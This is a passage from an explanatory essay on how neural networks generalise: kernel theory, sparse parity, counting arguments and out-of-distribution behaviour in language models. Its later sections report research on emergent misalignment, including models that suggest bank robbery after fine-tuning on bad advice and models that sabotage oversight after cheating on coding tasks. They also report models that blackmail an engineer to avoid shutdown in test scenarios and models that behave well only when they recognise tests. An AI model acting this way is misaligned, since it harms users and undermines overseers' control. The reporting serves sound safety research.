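In kernel regression, researchers can calculate what the preference is. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs. The sums of bumps in the results on overfitting are one example. Under suitable settings, the parameters of very wide networks barely move during training, so these networks behave like kernel regression with a fixed kernel, called the neural tangent kernel.

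For a given source of inputs, any such kernel splits into basic functions $\phi_i$, called eigenfunctions, which are uncorrelated with each other:

$$K(x,x') = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \phi_i(x)\,\phi_i(x').$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the kernel favours $\phi_i$. The target function is also a weighted sum of eigenfunctions, and Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, give a simple estimate of how much of each part the method learns. With n training examples and an exact fit, the learned fraction is on average

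$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}, \qquad \text{where } \kappa \text{ solves } \sum_i L_i = n.$$

More examples lower κ. The method learns a part almost completely when κ is far below that part's eigenvalue, and hardly at all when κ is far above it. In the earlier regression with 1,000 equally strong features and 100 examples, every part has the same eigenvalue, so the method learns 100/1,000 of each, and the weight on the correct coordinate averaged 0.1 instead of 1.

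Simon and colleagues prove that the learned fractions add up to exactly n for every kernel. They describe this as a stronger form of no free lunch, because a kernel that learns some functions better must learn others worse. Their formula for the individual fractions is not rigorous, but it agreed well with experiments, including networks trained on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) later proved estimates of this kind for a broad class of kernels.

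### Inputs with 100 binary variables

Suppose each input consists of 100 variables that are independently +1 or −1, and the kernel depends only on how many variables have the same value in both inputs. The eigenfunctions are then products of variables, and all products of the same number of variables have the same eigenvalue. There are 100 single variables, 4,950 products of two and 161,700 products of three. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives the general rule that the number of products of $l$ out of $d$ variables grows like $d^l$.

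The kernel treats all 4,950 pairwise products alike, so with n examples each gets an equal share of at most n/4,950. Learning a single pairwise product therefore takes about 5,000 examples, even if the other 4,949 are irrelevant to the answer. Learning a linear part takes on the order of 100 examples, and a three-way part about 160,000. The table applies the formula to a kernel that divides its total weight equally among products of one, two, three and four variables.

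| Training examples | Linear parts learned | Pairwise parts learned | Three-way parts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 44% | 2% |
| 100,000 | over 99% | 92% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 87% |

None of this requires training examples close to the new input. Even with 10,000 training examples, the nearest one typically differs from a new input in about 31 of the 100 variables. If the correct answer is the first variable, copying the nearest neighbour is right about 69 per cent of the time, whereas kernel regression is right practically every time. Kernel regression succeeds here despite the high dimension because the target is simple as measured by this kernel.

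When a target is complicated in this sense, fitting a small amount of data can give worse predictions than using no data. According to the formulas, the squared error on a three-way product after fitting 1,000 examples is about 8 per cent higher than the error from always predicting zero, because the fitted function puts weight on simpler products that happen to match the target on those examples.

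Longer products take too many examples to learn in practice. For the product of all d variables, known as the parity function, Simon and colleagues prove that the squared error of any rotation-invariant kernel is at least $(1 - n/2^{d-1})^2$ when d is odd. With 101 variables, a kernel would need at least 3.7 × 10²⁹ examples to halve the error of always predicting zero. More generally, with roughly $d^l$ examples, these kernels can learn only the part of the target made up of products of at most about l variables, a limit that *A Geometrical Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression and its Applications* (2024) calls the "polynomial barrier".

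### Learning which variables matter

Ordinary networks can get past this barrier because their parameters move enough to change which features they respond to. Suppose the answer is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ and there are 1,000 examples. The answer multiplied by x₁, x₂ or x₃ averages 1, while the answer multiplied by any of the other 97 variables averages about 0.06 above or below zero. A method that uses this difference to pick out the three relevant variables then has only eight products to consider, including the constant, and 1,000 examples are more than enough for that. The fixed kernel learns at most 0.6 per cent of the three-way product from the same data. Feature learning of this kind would also help with Domingos's example, in which 98 irrelevant features make the nearest neighbour useless.

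If the answer is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the clue disappears, because every other product of the variables is uncorrelated with the answer. This odd-or-even rule on a few hidden bits is known as sparse parity. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network, some with only ten hidden units, on parities of two to four bits out of at most 30. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent solved every combination they tried within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs.

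The error stays near 50 per cent for most of training and then drops suddenly, but Barak and colleagues show that the network makes steady progress that doesn't show up in the error. If the network were searching blindly, some runs would succeed early, and they saw no early successes in a million runs. A hidden unit with a curved or kinked activation function responds slightly to products of several bits, so the gradient is a little larger for the relevant bits than for the others. Training gradually amplifies this difference.

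The main advantage over a fixed kernel is that a network can be smaller, because it can find the few features it needs, whereas a kernel has to contain them all from the start. Even with feature learning, when the answers are noisy, the number of steps gradient descent needs on any architecture grows roughly as $n^k$, where n is the number of bits and k is the number that matter.

### A tiny rule and a protein

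A commenter on Davis's post about function approximation asked for a notion of simplicity that makes sparse parity complicated and protein structure simple. The commenter claimed that networks need exponential size to learn sparse parity, but the experiments contradict this when k, the number of bits that determine the parity, is small. The commenter is right that learning soon becomes impractical as k grows, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 bits out of 100.

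Description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is a misleading guide to whether gradient descent will find a solution. Naming 10 bits out of 100 takes only 44 bits of information, and nothing about protein structure is that compact. Description length is more useful for judging how much data a problem needs, since a few dozen more than 44 noise-free examples would single out the rule with near certainty.

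The number of interacting variables is a better predictor of difficulty. A rotation-invariant kernel learns a product of ten variables late, after many simpler functions, which matches the difficulty of parity. Proteins could be easier because many weaker patterns each explain part of the shape. For example, parts of a protein that touch tend to change together across related species, so pairs of positions carry information about the shape. A partly correct rule about proteins gives partly correct predictions, and training can improve it step by step, whereas a parity rule that uses only nine of the ten relevant bits does no better than guessing.

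This account of both cases is plausible, but it explains the results only after the fact. No one has written protein structure as a sum of eigenfunctions to predict how much data a network would need. The two examples do show that a function is simple only relative to a training method. Gaussian elimination, for example, finds even a ten-bit parity quickly if the answers contain no noise.

### A prediction as a sum over training examples

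A fixed kernel doesn't describe a network that learns features, but a changing one does. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, starts from the fact that each training step is a sum of contributions from the training examples. A contribution is larger when the model's current error on that example is larger. It changes the output at a new input x to the extent that the same parameter changes affect the output at both inputs. If the loss is half the squared error and the steps are infinitely small, adding up all the steps gives

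$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \int_0^T K_t(x, x_n)\,\bigl(y_n - f_t(x_n)\bigr)\,dt,$$

where $f_0$ is the untrained network, $f_T$ the trained one, and $y_n$ the correct answer for training input $x_n$. The similarity $K_t(x, x')$ is the dot product of the gradients of the output at x and x′ with respect to the parameters, at time t. Its total over training is the path kernel.

The architecture determines what gradients are possible, and the training data determine which of them the network ends up with. Domingos therefore goes too far in concluding that deep learning only selects from features the architecture fixes in advance and doesn't discover new representations. His formula also differs from an ordinary kernel machine, as he acknowledges in a remark, because the weight of each training example depends on the new input. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*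 (2023) removes the assumption of infinitely small training steps by writing the trained network as a combination of kernel machines, one for each step.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel) extends the formula to the training methods people use in practice, including Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. The extended formula holds on average over the randomness of training, with an error that shrinks with the learning rate. The proofs require smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although several of the experiments use it.

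Those experiments show the similarity changing as the network learns. In one, the network had to separate points on a circle from points in a slightly smaller disc inside it. The 100 training points nearest to a given point by ordinary distance were a mixture of both classes, but by the end of training, most of the 100 nearest by gradient similarity shared its label. With a square wave, two inputs on either side of a jump were close on the line but had low gradient similarity. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, similarities between images of the same class rose during training, while those between classes fell to nearly zero.

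Guo and colleagues also tested networks on unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on the digits 0 to 4 separated those digits clearly, but 5 to 9 formed no distinct groups. The letters M, N, U, V and A had uniformly low similarity to all the digits a network had learned. In a smaller example, they fitted a straight line with six ReLU units, one of which switched on only for inputs beyond the training range. Training never adjusted that unit, so it added an arbitrary slope to the network's output when a test input activated it.

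### Whether this brings interpolation back

The formula is a weighted sum over training examples, with weights that can be negative and need not add up to 1. Interpolation in the geometric sense needs a weighted average, so the formula doesn't show that networks interpolate between training examples that are close by a learned measure. A linear model also satisfies the formula, with the ordinary dot product as its similarity, and it can continue a straight line correctly to any distance. A sum over training examples can therefore go outside the range of the training answers, and can remain reliable far from the training inputs.

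The formula also holds for networks that fail to generalise, since a network trained on random labels is a sum over its training examples in exactly the same way as one that recognises digits. Saying that "the network interpolates in gradient space" therefore does not explain generalisation without a separate account of why the similarities suit the task. The same is true of coordinates chosen afterwards.

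Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks are all close in gradient space however far apart they are on the line. That would let a model continue the wave, but only if it already treats the peaks alike, which the networks of Ziyin and colleagues evidently did not. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) used the path kernel to study this and, according to Guo and colleagues, found perfect extrapolation in simple cases and failure on more complex tasks when inputs differed greatly from the training data.

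The path kernel's main limitation as a predictor is that computing it requires the whole course of training, so it can't show in advance what a network will learn. After training, it can flag a new input as unfamiliar before anyone knows the correct answer, and results on printed digits suggest that this is useful. Guo and colleagues also prove that the remaining error lies close to the functions that the final kernel cannot learn. But the proof assumes that training uses every possible input, so it doesn't cover errors caused by having too few examples.

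The account based on eigenvalues makes predictions in advance, including how fast the error will fall with more data, but it requires some knowledge of the target and a kernel that stays fixed.

### Counting functions

Some people try to predict what training selects by counting the alternatives. The general form of the argument is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect Ys, an X is much more likely (*counting arguments in ai safety*). In AI safety, the Xs are usually systems with harmful goals. Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise.

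Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 problems and generalised to new ones. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function chosen at random from those that fit the 992 examples has a 1 in 19,999 chance of solving each remaining problem. Its chance of solving more than half of them is about 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million.

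Networks can express functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but were right less than 53 per cent of the time on test data, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent, even though many of the bad solutions were close to the path it took.

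Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all possibilities when nothing favours any of them. The probabilities therefore depend on what one counts as a possibility. Their criticism is convincing against counting functions, since training clearly doesn't sample functions evenly. One objection is that researchers spent years finding methods that avoid overfitting, so the success of those methods doesn't show that bad outcomes were unlikely to begin with.

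The example also covers only test problems from the same source as the training problems. A preference that rules out nonsense on those test problems may still allow wrong sums for longer numbers, as the theorem on inputs from a larger space implies.

### Counting parameter settings

Counting parameter settings instead of functions can reverse the conclusion. Many settings produce the same function, and simple functions tend to be produced by far more settings than complex ones. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed that, among the settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more of parameter space than those that don't (the volume hypothesis). Gradient descent would then find good solutions mostly because they fill so much of the space.

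Guess and Check tests the hypothesis directly by drawing random parameter settings until one fits the training data. Suppose a random setting has a one-in-a-billion chance of computing the correct function. Guess and Check then tries at most about a billion settings, and the number of examples it needs scales with the natural logarithm of a billion, about 21. As in the bound that Wilson uses, the number of parameters doesn't matter.

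Experiments have given conflicting answers. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that gradient descent generalised better than random sampling, and that widening the networks helped gradient descent but made little difference to sampling. They could use only two classes and at most 32 training examples, because random guesses almost never fit more. Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the volumes indirectly with much larger datasets, and mostly found that typical fitting networks did at least as well as trained ones.

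Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that dataset size explained the difference. They trained networks with 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each +1 or −1, on 30, 300 or 600 images. To estimate how many parameter settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, they ran a random walk through the settings that becomes less likely to revisit combinations it has often visited. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew. This reconciles the earlier results fairly well, although 600 images is a small dataset.

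Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that, in the settings they study, Guess and Check generalises worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. Sparse parity is another case that volume can't fully explain. Barak and colleagues point out that a random network has an exponentially small chance of resembling the right parity, yet gradient descent finds it far faster than random search would.

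### The Bayesian version

Singular learning theory is a more refined way of counting parameter settings. It replaces gradient descent with an idealised Bayesian learner, which gives each setting a probability according to how well it fits the data. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, explains that such a learner weighs accuracy against the amount of room around a solution. For a region of parameter settings whose best member has an average loss of L on n examples, the quantity to minimise is approximately

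$$nL + c \ln n.$$

The learning coefficient c measures how fast the volume of parameter settings with loss within a given tolerance of the minimum shrinks as that tolerance is reduced. For one parameter w with loss w², a tolerance 10,000 times smaller reduces the range of allowed w to a hundredth of its size, so c is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range shrinks only to a tenth, so c is 1/4. In classical statistics c is half the number of parameters, which would imply poor generalisation for a large network. Networks can have a much smaller c because many changes to their parameters hardly affect the output.

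The formula implies that the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose one region has c = 10 and another has c = 50 but a loss lower by 0.01. The learner favours the simpler region until there are about 43,000 examples, and the more accurate one after that.

How far this applies to real training is uncertain. Hoogland acknowledges that treating gradient descent as a Bayesian learner leaves a gap that experiments have to fill. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that the formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data, and that for networks with many parameters, the errors with realistic amounts of data could be enormous.

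Joar Skalse's more fundamental objection, in *my criticism of singular learning theory*, is that a preference for solutions that occupy a large volume of parameter space explains why a huge network needn't overfit, but not why the preferred functions suit real problems. The same mathematics would apply to a model designed so that its largest-volume solutions computed useless functions. Any explanation of generalisation has to show why its preference suits real problems, because the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no preference is good for every problem.

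## What this means for claims about large language models

Three claims rely on some idea of what lies outside the data: that networks only interpolate (A), that practically everything is extrapolation (B), and that one can predict a network by continuing the trend of its training data (C). Anyone can see where the data end in a plot of a sine wave, but nobody can see this in text, so the meaning of each claim depends on where one draws the edge.

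### Inside and outside for text

A language model's tokens come from a fixed list of perhaps 50,000. The order of the list is arbitrary, so token 7,000 does not lie between tokens 6,999 and 7,001 in any useful sense. One can write tokens as coordinates without implying an order by giving each position in the text 50,000 coordinates, setting one to 1 and the rest to 0. Each text is then a corner of a many-dimensional solid, just as each string of binary digits was a corner of a cube.

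In these coordinates, Claim B is trivially true of text. Each text is a corner, so a new text lies outside the convex hull of the training texts unless it repeats one of them exactly. A training article with one comma removed is therefore outside the hull, and so is a page of random tokens. The bounding box has the opposite problem, because it contains every possible text once every token has appeared in every position. Checking whether a text has appeared before doesn't help much either, because there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens and most new passages of that length match nothing in the training data.

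*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far a text is from the nearest training text. One distance it suggests is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two sequences have different tokens. This is easy to compute but a poor measure of difference in meaning. Replacing "safe" with "lethal" in a sentence about a drug reverses the meaning by changing one word, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning the same.

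The method makes up for this with an inductive bias, the assumption that inserting synonyms shouldn't change what comes next. During both training and use, it inserts synonyms of some words at random places and predicts the next token from the altered text. This improved predictions on unfamiliar text in the paper's experiments, and it helps to the extent that the assumption is true.

### An island, a lake and a bay

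In an online discussion about training AI systems to behave ethically, someone who had spent two decades in a laboratory that modelled the brain with neural networks drew generalisation as a two-dimensional map. Land is what the training data cover, and water is everything else. The example was a network that learns to recognise forks:

- A new fork of a similar design, seen from a familiar angle, is near the shore.
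- A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far out at sea.
- If the training forks have three or five tines, a fork with four is in a lake, with data all around it but none close by.
- If the training forks have three to five tines, a fork with six is in a bay. It is within the range of the data in its material, shape and lighting, but outside it in the number of tines.

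The map was part of an argument for wider training data. A company that trains a chatbot on small tasks and hopes it will still behave well when running the world is relying on how it behaves far outside its training data. Training on some high-stakes decisions, such as whether to evade human control, would extend the range of situations the data covers.

One commenter had been asking researchers for a couple of years what the dimensions of such a map are, without getting a good answer. The commenter wrote that being inside or outside the distribution makes sense for a function of real numbers, but less so for sequences of tokens with no natural order. Judging a text's familiarity by how well the model predicts it seemed circular, because unfamiliar texts are just the ones it predicts badly. The commenter could still think of some inputs that were plainly familiar and others that weren't,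 and so considered the problem unsolved but not hopeless.

The mapmaker replied that the dimensions are abstract, such as harmlessness or following instructions, but admitted that nobody knows how training arranges them. Training a model to be honest might strengthen a general feature for honesty, or a narrower one for honesty when someone can check.

Another commenter called any such map misleading. A model's activations have around 8,000 dimensions, so a short step from the bay in a random direction almost certainly leads out to sea, whereas on the map it often leads back to land. The commenter added that the effects the map shows are real, but that nobody can draw them in two dimensions without misleading people.

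That seems right, with one qualification. In 8,192 dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves an input only about 0.01 towards or away from the training data, because nearly all of the movement is perpendicular to that direction. This perpendicular movement makes generalisation harder only if it changes the correct answer or the network's output. Dimmer lighting, for example, doesn't change whether an object is a fork or a spoon. But inputs that fall outside the training range on at least one feature do become more common as dimensions are added. If an input has 100 independent features, each with a 1 per cent chance of being outside its training range, then 63 per cent of inputs are outside on at least one.

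Picturing the training data as land on a map is most misleading about how much more data is needed to cover a wider range of inputs. The first commenter feared that even a slightly wider range would thin out the data by many orders of magnitude. This is correct for data spread evenly over 100 dimensions, because extending every dimension by 10 per cent multiplies the volume by about 14,000. But if the network processes its features separately, each feature needs only about 10 per cent more examples. The case for wider training data therefore depends on how the network divides its inputs into features, and a map of the inputs cannot show that division.

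A reader in the same discussion raised a difficulty that forks don't have. Rare, high-stakes scenarios look artificial, so a model may recognise them as tests and behave well for that reason. These scenarios are then unusual in a way researchers didn't intend as well as in the way they did, and good behaviour in them may not carry over to real cases.

### The transistor and the Riemann hypothesis

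lsusr backed Claim A with the prediction that no GPT-style model will ever work out the transistor from text written in 1930 or earlier. Engineers first built one in 1947, but lsusr considered the task possible in principle. The Schrödinger equation had appeared in 1926, so the rest was a matter of logic and mathematics, which lsusr expected to be forever beyond GPT models. As a test this has a flaw, because someone had already proposed a field-effect transistor in 1926. A model that succeeded might only be recalling the proposal.

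The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a cleaner case because there was no proof to recall. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude, as the publication Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

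Claim A, in its ordinary sense, is therefore false. The proof was new to everyone, and a language model did much of the work of finding it. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This counts against the possible objection that Alpöge supplied the new ideas and Claude only filled in the details.

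Claude trained on modern mathematics, so the proof doesn't settle the bet about 1930. It does refute lsusr's reason for the bet, that such models would never manage the logic and mathematics. The sine-wave plot is still correct, but it was a mistake to treat a language model working on a problem as the same kind of case. One difference, which a reader of lsusr's post pointed out at the time, is that a system that generates and checks its own attempts isn't confined to the data people gave it. The program AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself and needed no games from outside.

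A weaker form of Claim A survives only because nobody has tested it. In this form, the proof lies between known proofs on some manifold of mathematical ideas, so Claude was still interpolating. But nobody specified the manifold or the distance measure before the proof appeared, and coordinates chosen afterwards can make the proof count as either interpolation or extrapolation. A proper test would fix a representation in advance and check whether the model fails more often on unsolved problems that are far from the training data. Even then, Chollet's version is about a single pass through a network, not the enormous number of steps needed to write millions of lines.

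### Equal test loss and different behaviour

Claim C can't be true without some further assumption. Researchers usually judge a language model by its test loss, which measures how well it predicts new text from the same source as the training text. But Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues point out in *Position* (2024) that two models can have the same test loss, even a perfect one, and behave differently on prompts that the source never produces.

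They illustrated this with a tiny language whose sentences, such as "aabb", follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has zero probability in the training data, and the training loss doesn't depend on how the model continues it. A model could still follow the first rule by adding "bb", which makes three of each letter.

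A transformer trained on this language completed such prompts according to the first rule 43.7 per cent of the time, averaged over 20 runs. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models, one with extra examples that encouraged following the rule and one with examples that discouraged it. All three models reached the same test loss but followed the rule at very different rates, so the 43.7 per cent must come from the inductive bias of the transformer and its training. It is unclear how impressive this rate is, because they compare it with that of an untrained network, which never follows the rule.

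Real text doesn't have such sharp limits, since almost any prompt has some small probability. Reizinger and colleagues therefore also proved an approximate version for a simplified source of text. If one model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, another can lack this ability and still match it arbitrarily closely in overall prediction, because the prompts that would reveal the difference are so rare. They add that two models with identical outputs can have different parameters, and so may diverge with further training on the same data.

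In 2024 this was mainly an argument from small examples and proofs. Since then, several groups have trained models on one kind of data and measured how the models' behaviour changed on another, which tests Claim C directly.

### Longer sums from a related task

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the digits in reverse order. The models failed on longer numbers. The researchers then trained new models on the same task and on two simpler tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where the carries occur. These models could often add numbers of up to 32 digits, although they had never seen a full addition longer than 16 digits.

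The same happened with text and mazes. One model learned to reverse strings of up to 32 characters and, separately, to swap their upper and lower case. It could do both at once on strings longer than the 16 characters it had practised on for the combined task. Learning to find the shortest path in mazes of up to 64 nodes helped a model trace a step-by-step search through mazes larger than the 32-node limit in its training for that task. This also worked when the two maze tasks were swapped.

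Training on an extra task with long inputs did not always help. Addition did not improve when the extra task was to copy the first of two long numbers, and learning to reverse long strings did not help a model copy them. The lengths of the two tasks also had to be fairly similar, and the effect was strongest when neither task was more than about twice as long as the other.

Continuing the trend in the addition data would not have predicted this. The models saw the same kind of full-addition examples whether or not they also learned other tasks, but their results beyond 16 digits differed. To predict that, one has to extrapolate along a direction that several tasks share, roughly "the same procedure, but longer", and know which tasks share it. Copying a string and reversing it evidently weren't related enough for the network, although people would consider them closely related. Cai and colleagues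 found that successful transfer tends to occur when the two tasks use the same attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, but one can only observe this after training.

The results also varied noticeably between five runs that differed only in their random starting parameters. This counts against Davis's remark that "the model is the dataset", since only some of the models trained on the same dataset could add long numbers.

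Earlier training on ordinary text also helped. Cai and colleagues took SmolLM, a language model with 360 million parameters, at various stages of its original training and trained it on addition and mazes. The later the stage, the better it did on longer inputs, even though the model couldn't add in this format beforehand and its original training hadn't included the maze symbols. The trend is smooth, and one could reasonably have extended it to the next stage, but it is a trend in the amount of original training, not in the content of the addition or maze examples.

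### From car repairs to bank robbery

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions and trained separate models on correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They tested the models on 44 questions, many of them unrelated to the training data.

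All the sets of wrong advice led to a similar degree of misalignment, and the correct advice led to none. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on wrong advice about cars. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The original model had suggested freelance work and selling valuables.

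Judged by topic, this looks far removed from the training data. Continuing the trend would have meant worse advice about cars, and perhaps about motorcycles. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for another direction, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each corresponding to a direction in the activations. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after training on wrong answers and added each one to the original model's activations to see its effect.

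Ten features had a strong effect. The strongest is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. It was active in every misaligned model they examined.

There was a trend to continue after all, because wrong advice about cars moved the model along a direction that also affects its answers about money. A low-dimensional picture describes this result fairly well, but it took an experiment to find the right direction among 2.1 million candidates.

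### How far one direction explains it

Later work has found similar directions in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with openly available parameters. Strengthening a single feature in a previously well-behaved model made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the view that the direction existed before the model's training on bad advice, and that this training only strengthened it.

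A single direction is too simple an explanation of emergent misalignment, though. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that weakened during training on bad data. Restoring some of these features realigned misaligned models, but weakening many of the same features in the original model caused little misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Pushing the model's activations along an honesty direction measured before this training reduced the share to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent. The direction therefore still represented honesty after the training, but it accounts for only about half of the rise in misaligned answers.

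The way researchers find these directions can also introduce errors. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. It averages each answer's activations over all tokens, subtracts the aligned average from the misaligned one for each prompt, and averages the 50 differences. As the paper acknowledges, the resulting direction may also capture differences in content or style. For example, if the misaligned answers are blunter, the direction will also include bluntness.

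A competing explanation is that further training makes a model forget its safety training. In one of Wang's experiments, models that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the others when trained on wrong advice. They had no safety training to forget, which suggests that forgetting isn't the whole explanation. But it may explain part of a result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) that the villain explanation doesn't predict. Models in that study were trained on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, and even the upvoted answers led to some broad misalignment, though less than the downvoted ones.

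### Predicting the change beforehand

OpenAI's rule of thumb, drawn from the persona results, is to predict how a model will generalise by asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. This adds a direction to Claim C, and it predicts better than continuing the trend by topic. It fits the contrast between right and wrong advice. It also fits an experiment in which Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for producing wrong answers without giving it any to copy. That model became misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" character.

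In other cases the rule gives no clear answer. Someone who gets mathematics wrong is more likely to be careless than malicious, yet training on wrong answers in mathematics did about as much damage as training on wrong answers about health. We would expect a person who cheats at work to be dishonest in general. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. We can think of a character to fit each result once we know it, but before the experiment several characters fit the same training data, just as several curves fit the same points.

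Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how predictable emergent misalignment is. Its severity varies between questions, and on a 100-point scale of harmlessness, one model's average ranged from 73 on some questions to 99 on others. The researchers recorded the activations that each question produced before the harmful training, and used them to predict the scores afterwards. The predictions explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions. That is well above chance, but it isn't quite a forecast, because the method learned from the trained model's scores on other questions. Researchers can use it to predict which questions will get the most harmful answers once they have some results, but not to predict beforehand whether training on financial advice will do harm at all.

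They also found that training moved the activations for training and test questions in similar directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated shifts would be almost perpendicular, so the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. In most cases, misalignment increased steadily as the model fitted the harmful data more closely, so once the direction is known, extrapolating along it works reasonably well.

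### Teaching by advice instead of example

The same question arises when a company wants good behaviour to spread. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe their attempts to prevent this. They measured how often a model took the harmful option in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

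Training on similar scenarios in which the AI resists the temptation helped surprisingly little. It worked much better when the AI in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons. To get these explanations, the researchers gave the AI extra instructions while it wrote the examples, then deleted the instructions. They also tried training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

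| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, AI resists and gives reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the advice, the data least like the test scenarios, worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled them, so nearness to the test did not decide the outcome. A model trained on the advice also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour than models trained on the scenarios. As in the situation Reizinger and colleagues described, two models got almost the same score and only a different test showed which had improved more widely, though here the score came from a behavioural test rather than the test loss.

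The quality of the answers may have mattered more than the subject of the conversations. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent, slightly higher than with the plain scenarios. In both kinds of data, well-reasoned answers accounted for most of the improvement on this test. The relevant direction seems to be something like "acts for good reasons" rather than "resembles the test", though Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

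The researchers didn't predict the first result, which they call surprising, and found it by trying many versions of the data. But they did predict the next one. If teaching the reasons was what helped, documents about the constitution should help too, even without dilemmas like those in the test. When they trained a model on such documents and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. They had correctly predicted the direction of the change but not its size, and 19 per cent is still high.

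The result of a smaller experiment would have been harder to predict. The researchers took ordinary training conversations about harmful requests and added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools that were of no use for the request. The model then improved faster on the test scenarios, in which an AI uses tools on its own. Apparently some of its good behaviour had depended on the input looking like a plain conversation.

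### Narrow lessons that stay narrow

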